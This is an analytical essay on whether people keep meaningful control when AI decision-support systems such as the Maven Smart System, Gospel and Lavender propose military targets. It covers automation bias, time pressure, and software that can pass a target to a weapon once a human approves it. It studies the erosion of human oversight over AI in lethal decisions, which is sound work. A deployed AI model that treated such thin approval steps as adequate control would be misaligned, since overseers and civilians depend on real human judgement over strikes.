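# Human control when AI decision-support systems advise military commanders

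## How AI decision-support systems enter military decisions

An AI decision-support system (AI DSS) is software that uses machine learning to analyse data and give a human decision-maker findings, predictions or recommendations, without itself applying force. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video and intercepted communications, propose targets, compare plans and estimate a weapon's effects on people and buildings near its aim point. A commander, or an officer acting for one, still takes the formal decision. How much that person actually decides depends on the shared decision-making space, meaning the data, displays, options, time limits and authorities within which staff and software together produce a decision. Human control means people's ability to understand, direct, change or stop that decision, and an officer who formally approves it can have very little control.

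### Rules, learned models and weapons

Militaries used computers to support decisions for decades before machine learning arrived. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Programmers write the formula, the same input always produces the same output, and an officer can check the calculation by hand. Such rule-based systems work poorly on messy problems, and those of the 1980s became impossible to maintain once developers had added too many rules.

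A learning system starts from examples instead. Developers supply images that people have labelled "missile", a training process fits a statistical model to them, and the software then scores each new object by how closely it resembles the labelled ones. Developers don't write the resulting rule themselves, so they can't simply read it to see how the system classifies objects. The political theorist Elke Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), recounts the case of a neural network that correctly separated wolves from dogs, but did so by the background of the photographs, snow for wolves and grass for dogs, so it would misclassify a dog photographed in snow. Some learned models also contain randomness and can return different outputs for the same input, which makes them even harder to predict.

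Neither kind of system is an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention once somebody has activated it. The same software can be part of either a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, depending on how people connect and use it. For example, a target-recognition program can mark a vehicle on an analyst's screen or guide a munition into it.

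*AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts AI DSS by function, following an expert consultation that the ICRC held with the Geneva Academy, a centre for the law of war. Descriptive systems collect and present data, predictive systems extrapolate from past patterns to what is likely, and prescriptive systems recommend what to do. Many systems do all three. The ICRC gives the example of a vehicle. A descriptive output labels it an armoured fighting vehicle. An output that goes further reports 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank posing a threat, and recommends long-range artillery. The second output answers whose vehicle it is, whether it is dangerous and how to respond, which were all questions for a staff officer.

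### The targeting cycle

Those answers matter most in targeting. The targeting cycle is the staff process that starts with a commander's aims, continues through finding, checking and approving targets, and ends with attack and assessment. For planned targets, it can take weeks or months. When a target has just appeared, staff must complete the same steps much faster, and air-defence crews may have seconds.

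A cycle might begin with the aim of stopping rocket fire on a town. Intelligence staff collect what they can about the launchers and the people who run them, and software usually first enters here. Search tools pull every report that mentions a name or a place. Fusion tools combine sources, for example by matching an unfamiliar radar return on a road with a camera image to identify it as a truck. Detection tools flag objects that resemble a known weapon, or activity that departs from a baseline of normal life. Network analysis infers roles from behaviour. For example, a person who receives far more calls than anyone else in a suspected group may be its coordinator. These inferences are fragile, since two fighters may talk every day because they are cousins.

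Such findings lead to a target nomination, which is a proposal to consider a person, place or object for attack. Software can generate nominations in bulk and rank them by priority. In practice, the ranking determines which ones the staff study carefully and which they never reach. People then vet the nominations by checking the targets' identity, military value and legal status. If the operation involves more than one strike, planners draw up courses of action, which are possible plans with forces, timing and expected effects, for a commander to choose from.

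Staff next match weapons to targets. Optimisation programs can allocate limited aircraft and munitions across a long list of targets, and modelling programs predict what a given warhead will do to a structure. Collateral damage estimation builds on that modelling. A user enters the weapon, how it will arrive, the type of target and the civilians or civilian buildings nearby, and the software returns a score. In many modern forces, the decision goes to a more senior commander if the score is above a fixed threshold. The estimate also informs the judgement of proportionality. The law of war forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated, but it leaves that judgement to people. During the attack, staff watch for changes that ought to halt it. Afterwards, they assess the damage and decide whether to strike again or open an investigation.

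If a military links its tools so that one program's detection feeds another's plan and a third's choice of weapon, an early mistake can carry through every step, with fewer people in a position to catch it. The same linkage saves time. In the ICRC report, Holland Michel cites estimates that searching for and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours. He adds that checking the output must not take longer than before, which is a demanding requirement for a system that its users barely understand.

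Uncertainty enters at many places along the way:

- Sensors have blind spots. A courtyard that looks empty from above may have people under its roof.
- An adversary can broadcast false signals.
- Staff can set a system up wrongly. Before the American air strike on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, operators had failed to load a list of protected sites into the aircraft's guidance system, and this contributed to the misidentification.
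- The model may omit something that matters, such as the weather, or the display may bury it.
- The user may be exhausted.

The confidence score deserves particular suspicion. A score of 85% measures how closely an object matches patterns in earlier data, so it is an imperfect guide to whether this vehicle, on this road, is a tank. It becomes less reliable as the terrain or the enemy's habits depart from the training data. Designers have no accepted standard for conveying these doubts, and displaying every one may overload the person who has to decide.

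### Where people can exercise control

The usual terms for the human role come from debates about autonomous weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) defines three. A human *in* the loop must authorise the release of force. A human *on* the loop supervises a system that can find and fire on targets, perhaps with a few seconds to veto an attack. A human *off* the loop has no involvement or oversight. AI decision-support systems keep a human in the loop by design, but Bode objects that the phrase draws attention to the last moment of a long process and away from earlier stages such as data preparation. She proposes following control across a system's whole life, from research and testing through use to evaluation and retirement.

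People can exercise control over an AI decision-support system at several points. Officials choose which system to buy and for what task. Commanders set thresholds and rules in advance. Staff officers check individual outputs against other evidence and can reject them. Someone can stop an attack already under way. Afterwards, reviewers can examine what happened and change the system or the rules.

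An invented example shows how software can narrow every one of these. A brigade is hunting rocket launchers in a farming district. Its system has processed drone video of 900 vehicles overnight, and at dawn the targeting officer's screen lists 40 of them, ranked by score. The first is a flatbed truck in a shed. Its entry shows a score of 0.91, a close-up image, two intercepted radio messages, an estimate of civilian harm marked "low", and a clock showing the six minutes left before the drone must leave.

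The army chose this system after trials in a desert, where there were no farm trucks it could mistake for launchers, and the officer cannot reopen that choice at dawn. The commander set the display threshold at 0.8, but the officer cannot see on any screen how many ordinary farm trucks in this district score above it. The officer checks the output by reading the entry, which lists only evidence that the truck is a launcher. Footage from the previous day shows the same truck carrying hay, but it is in an archive that takes ten minutes to search. The officer may refuse the target, but must then write a justification while 39 entries wait. After approval, somebody would have to see a child walk into the yard to stop the strike, and by then the drone has left. A later review will find a log showing that a qualified officer approved a high-scoring, low-harm target within the time allowed, with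 no record of the hay.

Nobody in this story has surrendered any authority, and the software has worked as its makers intended.

### A tool, or a share in the judgement?

One could say that the brigade used a tool badly. Many officials think of AI DSS as tools. Frank Whitworth, then director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, called the American targeting platform Maven Smart System a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker" (quoted in Nadibaidze, *Do AI Decision Support Systems ‘Support’ Humans in Military Decision-Making*, 2024). Bode finds the same assumption in American and British military planning, where planners assign machines the work they do best, leave the rest to people, and expect the people in charge to benefit.

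The strongest argument for the tool view is that it keeps responsibility with the person who makes the decision. Holland Michel argues in the ICRC report that a person who does exactly what the software proposes has still made a decision, and ought to be able to decide correctly when the output is wrong. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did so when he disregarded a warning system that falsely showed incoming missiles, which helped prevent a nuclear retaliation. If the machine counts as a partner in the decision, an officer who acts on a false warning can blame the machine.

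The rival view starts from distributed agency, the idea that people and machines share the capacity to choose and act, so that neither makes the decision alone. Bode argues that agency lies in the interaction and that examining the human and the software separately will not reveal it. She places working practices on a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human judgement to those that favour the machine's output. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that the interaction rarely involves just one person and one program. Several systems inform several people at different stages, and having a human somewhere in the process does not guarantee any particular quality of involvement.

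Anna Rosalie Greipl's *Deciding with AI Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes how developers build their own assumptions into a system when they choose data and decide what counts as a threat, and how the system's outputs then affect the way users classify the people they see. In her example, software that looks for threats in the way people walk flags a disabled civilian as suspicious because the person's gait or walking aid does not appear in the training data. An officer who shares the developers' assumptions about how a harmless person moves will probably not notice the mistake.

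The best argument for the distributed view is that officers need something independent of an output to check it against, yet an AI DSS often supplies both the claim and the material for checking it. The brigade's officer compared a score with a picture that the same software had cropped. The tool view has trouble explaining this because it assumes that the machine adds information without changing human judgement. Bode notes that giving humans and machines the tasks each does best has a long record of creating new weaknesses, including people's difficulty staying alert while monitoring a machine.

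One weakness of the distributed view is that Bode's spectrum has no scale, which gives a military staff little to measure when working out where its own procedure falls. Another worry is that the view could give people an excuse to avoid responsibility. Bode replies that the present arrangement already treats people unfairly because it makes the last person in the chain a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for someone who absorbs the blame for a process they hardly influenced. Bode also wants to keep human decision-makers, and wants militaries to map where the balance between human and machine lies for each task. She suggests that a tilt towards the machine may matter less in data processing than in target nomination.

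The two camps disagree less about who should answer for a strike than about whether a commander's judgement stays the same when the information behind it comes through the system. The distributed view looks stronger on that question, and armies partly concede it, since they buy AI DSS expecting commanders to decide differently with them. The tool view works better as a standard. The ICRC is making a demand when it writes that decision-support systems "must remain tools", and it goes on to list the conditions users would need to meet it, including time to deliberate and a second source to check the output against.

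### What limits the person at the screen

Schwarz gives the most detailed account of why that standard is hard to meet, describing cognitive, epistemic and temporal limits on control. Her subject is AI-enabled weapons with a human still in the chain, not advisory software, but she is concerned with an arrangement found in both, in which a program proposes a target within seconds and an operator acts on it with a click.

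The cognitive limit concerns how people think when a computer has already given an answer. Drawing on the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Schwarz distinguishes deliberate reasoning, which is slow and suits important decisions, from the automatic reasoning people use for everyday tasks. When people reason automatically, they fit fragments into a familiar story, suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. They tend to reason this way when working with fast computer systems. People also attribute intention and expertise to a machine whose workings they cannot see, much as they do with one another, and so come to treat it as the expert and themselves as the novice.

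One result is automation bias, which means relying on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A user may act on wrong advice, as when an officer approves the farm truck because its score is high, or may miss something the system failed to report, such as the launcher that scored 0.79 and never appeared on the screen. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been better. It often occurs after people see the system make a mistake. For example, an officer who has seen several false warnings of civilians near a target may dismiss a correct one. Nadibaidze treats these errors as over-trust and under-trust. Both matter when interpreting a unit's record, because a high refusal rate shows that officers are willing to reject proposals, but not that they rejected the right ones. Experiments can measure how often people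 make each error.

Schwarz allows that training and long experience might overcome the cognitive limit, but answers that there is also an epistemic one. To intervene sensibly, an operator needs some sense of what the system does well and when it goes wrong, and people develop this slowly, through use. AI systems depend on frequent updates, so the system keeps changing after the operator has learned to understand it. The system is also limited to what someone has turned into data. Friendship, enmity and kinship are much harder to label than a chair, yet in war they are often what distinguishes a fighter from a neighbour. Schwarz contrasts the machine with a human superior. A subordinate who receives a doubtful order usually knows enough about the commander's background, preferences and prejudices to judge whether to challenge it, whereas an operator who receives an opaque recommendation has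 no such knowledge to draw on.

The most obvious limit is time. When a system works faster than people can follow, they may not realize they should have intervened until it is too late. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this danger in 1960. Schwarz adds, more subtly, that software that predicts and prescribes presents the future as a list of things to do, which creates urgency that the situation itself may not contain.

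She concludes that morally meaningful control over such weapons is doubtful, though she still values the phrase as a legal safeguard. Her argument is conceptual, supported by research in psychology, and does not measure how often control fails in any particular headquarters. It is also more convincing for a six-minute decision than for a six-week one, because staff who plan a strike over weeks have time to search the archive, ask a second analyst and find the hay. The ICRC points out that soldiers already recognise "tactical patience", deliberately slowing down, as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The enemy imposes some deadlines, for example by launching a missile, but others result from how a headquarters has chosen to work, as in the case of the brigade, which could have sent a second drone or let the truck go.

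## The Maven Smart System: from sensor data to an approved strike

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main platform for finding targets and getting strikes on them approved. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision, software trained to recognise objects in images. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*), and the data company Palantir replaced it. The platform now combines many kinds of intelligence and tracks a target from first detection to damage assessment.

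Only part of the Maven Smart System is AI. Computer vision marks objects, a language model (AI that reads and writes text) helps planners sort intelligence, and ordinary workflow software routes requests between desks. The difference matters for human control because a user can check a routing rule much more easily than a language model's ranking. Some details remain secret. For *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology interviewed the soldiers and contractors who developed the system, but deliberately left out operational details. Much of the other public information comes from Army articles, public demonstrations and press reports.

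### Putting objects on the map

The process starts with data engineering. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and other sources into a common operating picture, a single shared map of the battlefield. Staff previously worked across eight or nine separate systems. In Briefly's *The Pentagon provided a rare inside look at Palantir's Project Maven*, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalls that people were "literally moving detections left and right" between systems.

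Users can choose which algorithms to run on the data, but not where satellites have passed or which feeds engineers have connected. The software also limits what each person sees by role and security clearance. An empty area on the map may therefore mean that nothing is there, that no sensor covered it, or that the user lacks permission to see the data.

The next step uses computer vision. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting officer in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, gives a detailed public description of it in the U.S. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. BAS-T (Broad Area Surveillance – Targeting) is the part of Maven that searches satellite images, covering hundreds of kilometres at once. It works on ordinary photographs and on synthetic-aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes and so works at night and through cloud. The models look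 for objects such as missile launch vehicles, towed artillery, radars and ships. Analysts accept or reject the detections, and their answers help improve the models.

An analyst can remove a mark the model has wrongly put on a combine harvester, but can find an object the model missed only by searching the image by eye, which is the work the tool is meant to save. Developers also decide in advance which classes of object the models recognise. If they have trained a class for radars but none for clinics, a clinic next to a radar gets no mark, and the screen looks the same as if the clinic weren't there. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that people must be able to interpret an algorithm's outputs in light of its training data to recognise developing patterns of civilian harm.

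Users have had some influence over the models. The 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers and developers worked side by side on a 90-day cycle of building, testing and feedback. Soldiers told Probasco's team that when changing weather made an algorithm perform worse, they noticed and had the developers improve it. This is a fairly strong form of control, since the users changed how the system would behave next time. But it depended on soldiers spotting the decline and being able to reach the developers, and a headquarters in the middle of a war may not be able to do either.

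As soon as the software has processed an image, its detections appear on the map for the whole staff. The imagery analyst and the artillery intelligence officer see a new mark at the same moment, before anyone has vetted it. This saves staff the time of passing reports along and lets several people question a mark together. It also removes a filter, because artillery officers used to hear about most objects only after an analyst had judged them worth reporting.

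### Choosing and ranking targets

Staff vet the detections against documents that the commander approved earlier. A high-payoff target list names the kinds of enemy equipment most worth attacking. Target selection standards set how accurate and recent the information must be, and an attack guidance matrix sets out how and when to attack each kind of target. The commander has therefore made part of the decision before any particular target appears. Staff can find that a detection fails the standards, but they are applying the commander's judgement about a type of target, and they have to notice when a particular one is unusual.

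Detections that go forward enter Target Workbench, a tool inside Maven where staff prioritise them and send them to firing units. The tool is workflow software, and its ranking is comparatively easy to question. If a launcher is ranked above a truck, an officer can check the commander's list to see why.

Language models came later. In November 2024, Palantir said it would integrate Claude, Anthropic's language model, into software for US intelligence and defence agencies, NDTV reported. Klare writes that commanders could then use the combined system to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review damage reports and produce new lists, all within minutes. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), written by a former naval intelligence officer who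 now studies military technology, gives a simpler account in which Maven's own algorithms identify potential targets in satellite and other intelligence, and Claude helps planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities.

Other reporting supports a large role for Claude. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* cites three people familiar with the system who said it helped with real-time targeting and prioritisation in Iran, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had confirmed Claude was key to its preparations. These accounts are clearer about what the combined system could do than about what Claude contributed to any one strike. "Helping with prioritisation" could mean that Claude ranked the targets or that it summarised reports for a planner who then ranked them.

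A language model's ranking is also harder to check than Target Workbench's. NDTV describes a Palantir demonstration in which the software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite images, and the analyst then questions a chatbot. Follow-up questions can expose a weak answer, but the model still supplies the evidence, much as the brigade's officer had only the software's own entry to rely on. Reading the original reports is a better test but takes longer. An analyst needs knowledge from outside the conversation to notice that something is missing from the list.

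The model can also change. The Pentagon barred Anthropic in early 2026, after the company refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. A senior Pentagon official claimed that forces had also used Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, in the strikes on Iran, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD ordusunun İran saldırılarında Grok kullandığı iddia edildi* (2026). Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that "it's our stack that runs the LLMs", which suggests that Palantir can replace the language model and keep the rest of the platform. Schwarz's point about frequent updates applies even more strongly to a change of model, since an officer who has learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn its successor's errors from scratch, possibly on a screen that looks much the same.

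### Weapons and approval

Maven next identifies the friendly unit best placed to attack and generates courses of action that specify the direction of attack, the munitions and other details. Much of this is calculation from positions, ranges and available weapons, which conventional optimisation software can do. An officer can ask for a different unit or weapon, but someone must then take the time to plan that alternative, whereas the proposed option is already worked out.

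Stanley demonstrated the whole sequence at a Palantir conference in March 2026, describing it as "left click, right click, left click". Workflow software sends the request from intelligence analysts to the people who choose targets, then to a firing unit, and then back to analysts who assess the damage. During an exercise in January 2023, the corps used this chain to send targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52, which dropped live bombs on a range in North Carolina. Staff also showed that they could complete the formal review for sensitive targets, which need special approval, within two hours.

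A two-hour review takes far longer than three clicks, and it gives the reviewer time to call another headquarters, ask for an older image or wait for a second sensor. The reviewer can also send the request back. By this stage, however, other people and programs have already determined what the object is, where it is, how important it is and what should hit it. The approver can refuse the whole package, but reopening one part of it means sending work back to an earlier step.

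Approval may also be the last human step before a strike. Janes, a defence publisher, spoke with Palantir representatives in May 2026 and reported that the software can run automatically until a human approves a target, and then connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave the approval through a phone or tablet. Palantir's UK defence lead said that a human remains in the loop and that the system can adapt to what a military requires. The customer therefore largely decides how much checking happens between approval and launch, and two armies with the same software could choose very differently.

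### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Scarlet Dragon started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters, according to the US Department of War. Within a few years, Probasco reports, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

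The result is impressive, but it comes from exercises, where practice targets on a military range have no families living nearby. The general who championed the project judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, so the developers worked to improve efficiency. Some of the 2,000 people presumably copied coordinates from one system to another, which is slow, error-prone work worth eliminating. Others would have been second and third readers of the same evidence. The headcount alone doesn't show how many of each the software replaced.

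Army leaders want a firing headquarters to be able to make 1,000 high-quality decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If 20 people share the work, each person has 72 seconds per decision. Many dismissals would be easy, such as when the model has marked a fishing boat as a warship. But the corps trains for quantity. In an exercise in June 2023, the organisers injected thousands of detections into one area to put analysts under stress.

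Real operations then reached a comparable scale, over days instead of hours. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first month. In April, the White House counted more than 13,000 for the first 38 days of the American campaign. Foreign Policy In Focus, a commentary site, puts the total at 13,500 US strikes and writes that Maven supported almost all of them.

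The war also spread the system through the armed forces. About 50,000 people used Maven in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a conference of Pentagon officials. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year. This formal status brings long-term funding.

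### How long can a reviewer look?

As a rough illustration with invented staffing figures, suppose 20 reviewers each work one 12-hour shift to check 1,000 targets in a day. Together they have 240 hours, or 14,400 minutes, which allows 14.4 minutes per target. If two reviewers must check each target independently, each reviewer has 7.2 minutes for it.

Rejections also take time. If the reviewers reject one nomination in five, they have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, and the time for each check falls to about 11.5 minutes. This calculation includes no time for breaks or for discussing hard cases with colleagues. A reviewer can open a file and compare it with a recent image in 11 or 14 minutes, but doesn't have time to wait for a new satellite pass or find an analyst who knows the street.

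After the opening day, reviewers would have more time for each strike. The remaining 12,000 strikes over 37 days average about 324 a day, which would give the same 20 people roughly 44 minutes for each. A commander could also bring in more reviewers, though skilled imagery analysts and lawyers are harder to add than user accounts in a military that already has 100,000 Maven users. All of these figures depend more on how many people a headquarters assigns to checking than on the software.

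A defender of the campaign can fairly reply that reviewers didn't start from nothing on the first morning, because militaries prepare many targets long before a war. The White House count includes 1,450 industrial targets and 1,500 air-defence targets. Factories and many radar sites don't move, so staff could have studied them for months or years. The Georgia Tech article makes a related point, attributing American use of AI in war to decades of investment in infrastructure and skilled people.

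If 900 of the first 1,000 targets came from finished files and each needed only a five-minute update, the updates would take 4,500 minutes, leaving the reviewers 99 minutes for each of the other 100. Something like this probably happened on the first day, though the true proportions are not public.

Preparation helps less as a war goes on. The stock of finished files shrinks, and Maven can turn damage reports into new target lists within minutes, so later strikes are more likely to rest on hurried staff work. Even a file that was reviewed thoroughly in 2019 may now be out of date, so the reply also holds only if five minutes is enough to discover that an old file is wrong. That kind of check seems to have failed for a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

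### Time that is scarce, and time that people make scarce

Whether 14 minutes is too short depends partly on why it is 14 minutes. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes inherent from induced scarcity of time.

Time is inherently scarce when the situation sets the deadline. Amoroso and colleagues give the example of a nuclear attack warning, where a missile typically takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early warning hope that software will recognise a launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues doubt that leaders would gain time. Even a very accurate detector can raise a rare false alarm, and it may make mistakes that no human observer would. Because acting on a false alarm could start a nuclear war, people would have to check every alarm, which may use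 up all the time the software saved.

Induced scarcity of time arises when superiors press people to decide as fast as software produces recommendations. In Israeli targeting in Gaza, for example, intelligence sources said they were judged by how many targets they produced. A decision about a building that will still be there tomorrow does not have to be made in seconds, so superiors could choose to allow more time.

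A headquarters using Maven can face both kinds of scarcity on the same day. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would happen if a reviewer took another hour. The scarcity is inherent if a mobile launcher would drive away and fire at a city, and induced if the day's total would be 990 instead of 1,000.

The opening of a war is harder to classify. The United States and Israel chose the date of the attack on Iran, so they could have given reviewers another week. But once the bombing starts, the other side hides and scatters what it has left, so striking many sites at once has military value. Klare reports that US officials also see reselecting targets quickly as a way to stop Iran from restoring what it has lost. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, said the tools help leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". These are reasons to carry out strikes quickly,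 but not to postpone checking a fixed site until the campaign is under way.

They also assume that faster targeting brings military success. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. This doesn't show that slower targeting would have worked better, since a campaign can fail for many reasons. But if the extra strikes achieved little, there was little benefit in giving reviewers less time.

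### A vehicle that people had missed

The war in Iran is too recent and too secret for anyone outside the military to measure how Maven affected civilians there. Shabibi instead investigated the system's early years. Airwars, a group that records civilian harm in war, published the investigation with The Intercept in November 2026.

One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was getting a lift home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his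 right arm and some use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

The software correctly detected a vehicle that people had overlooked. If the vehicle had carried fighters coming to rescue al-Baghdadi, the same detection would now be a standard example of AI protecting soldiers. The detection did not identify the people inside, so somebody still had to work out who they were while a raid was in progress nearby. The commander kept full authority to hold fire, but without the software there might have been no decision to make, because nobody had noticed the men.

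Better detection gives a commander more objects to judge. Unless methods of identifying people improve at a similar rate, more of those judgements will concern objects that have been located precisely but barely identified. This problem is different from a wrong recommendation, and the usual safeguard, a human who can say no, works poorly against it.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

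Shabibi also compares American strikes in Somalia in the two years on either side of Maven's arrival with US special forces at Baledogle Airbase there in December 2017, using the lowest documented number of civilian deaths. Airwars has tracked alleged US strikes in the country since 2007. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of the investigation, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

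| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, but the larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is fairly weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With counts this small, the difference between those rates could easily arise by chance.

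Several other things changed around the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, but the administration loosened those rules. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and private contractors took on a larger role. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the harm from each one without new software. The comparison also lacks a control group, such as a similar campaign without Maven over the same four years.

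The quality of the early models is also a concern. Manson reports that the first generation's detection accuracy was below 30 percent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, because developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars, and Manson writes that mistakes there carried less operational risk. This would make Somalia an attractive place to test an immature system, though it would be hard to learn there whether the system hurt civilians.

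The Somali record offers a modest test of the claim that AI makes targeting more precise and so protects civilians. If Maven had that effect in Somalia, it was too weak to detect among the other factors that affected civilian deaths. The record also can't show that Maven caused more deaths.

### Can the same software protect civilians?

The claim that AI targeting software could help protect civilians is plausible and has serious supporters. Software that finds a launcher in a crowded district could also detect the people around it. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from CNA, a US research organisation that works for the military, looks for uses of AI that would reduce the danger to civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* reports similar hopes, along with the objection that no technology can replace professional judgement. A Palantir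 spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, takes a position between the company and its critics. It argues that the problem in the Minab strike was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, not the presence of AI, and that the US military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm.

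That fits what is known about Maven better than a general defence or condemnation of the software. Suppose a search that took two hours now takes ten minutes. A headquarters can use the saved time to run eleven more searches, or to find out who lives next to the launcher. The corps's exercises, the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour and the first day in Iran all suggest that the time goes to more searches. Each strike could then become somewhat safer for civilians while the total number killed still rises, because there are so many more strikes.

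To find out which of these has happened, investigators would need to know which strikes used AI and for what. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent asked about AI in specific strikes, a spokesperson said the military has "no way of knowing" whether it was used.

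## Gospel and Lavender in Gaza: approving machine-made target lists

Israeli soldiers have told journalists much more about checking AI-generated targets in Gaza than American officers have said about Maven. The soldiers' accounts concern the war that followed Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023. Gaza's health authorities say Israel's campaign has killed more than 73,000 Palestinians, as Balmer reports in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026).

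The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) entered the war with a target bank, a store of coordinates and names that analysts had compiled over years. Analysts had to confirm each entry with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to approve it. The Washington Post reported these details in December 2024 after interviewing more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. The bank soon ran low. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. When the chief of staff said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets.

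### Places, people and homes

Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) proposes places to attack. The Post describes it as a set of hundreds of predictive algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite footage and social networks, and return the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and other targets. One algorithm searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. A former officer said the tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before Gospel, and that Gospel produced 100 a day.

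Lavender gives each person in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed the system in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site. His article, *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), draws on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. It also revealed Where's Daddy, a tool that tracks people on the target list and signals when one of them has entered the family home.

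Gospel may list a place because of its link to a person. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) describes Gospel as an aggregator that links a person of interest to a location that recurs in reports about that person, and predicts that the location would often be the family home. An officer who approves a building may therefore be approving an attack on a suspected member of Hamas, and may be relying on someone else's judgement that the suspicion is right.

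### From phone records to a score

Taylor Kate Woodcock, who studies international law, and Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist, published a paper on Lavender in June 2026. In an interview about the paper, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), they say the system uses positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers start with a small group of confirmed militants and a very large group of people they have confirmed nothing about. Software compares everyone's phone locations, contacts, payments, movements and family ties with those of the confirmed group, and gives each person a score based on the similarity.

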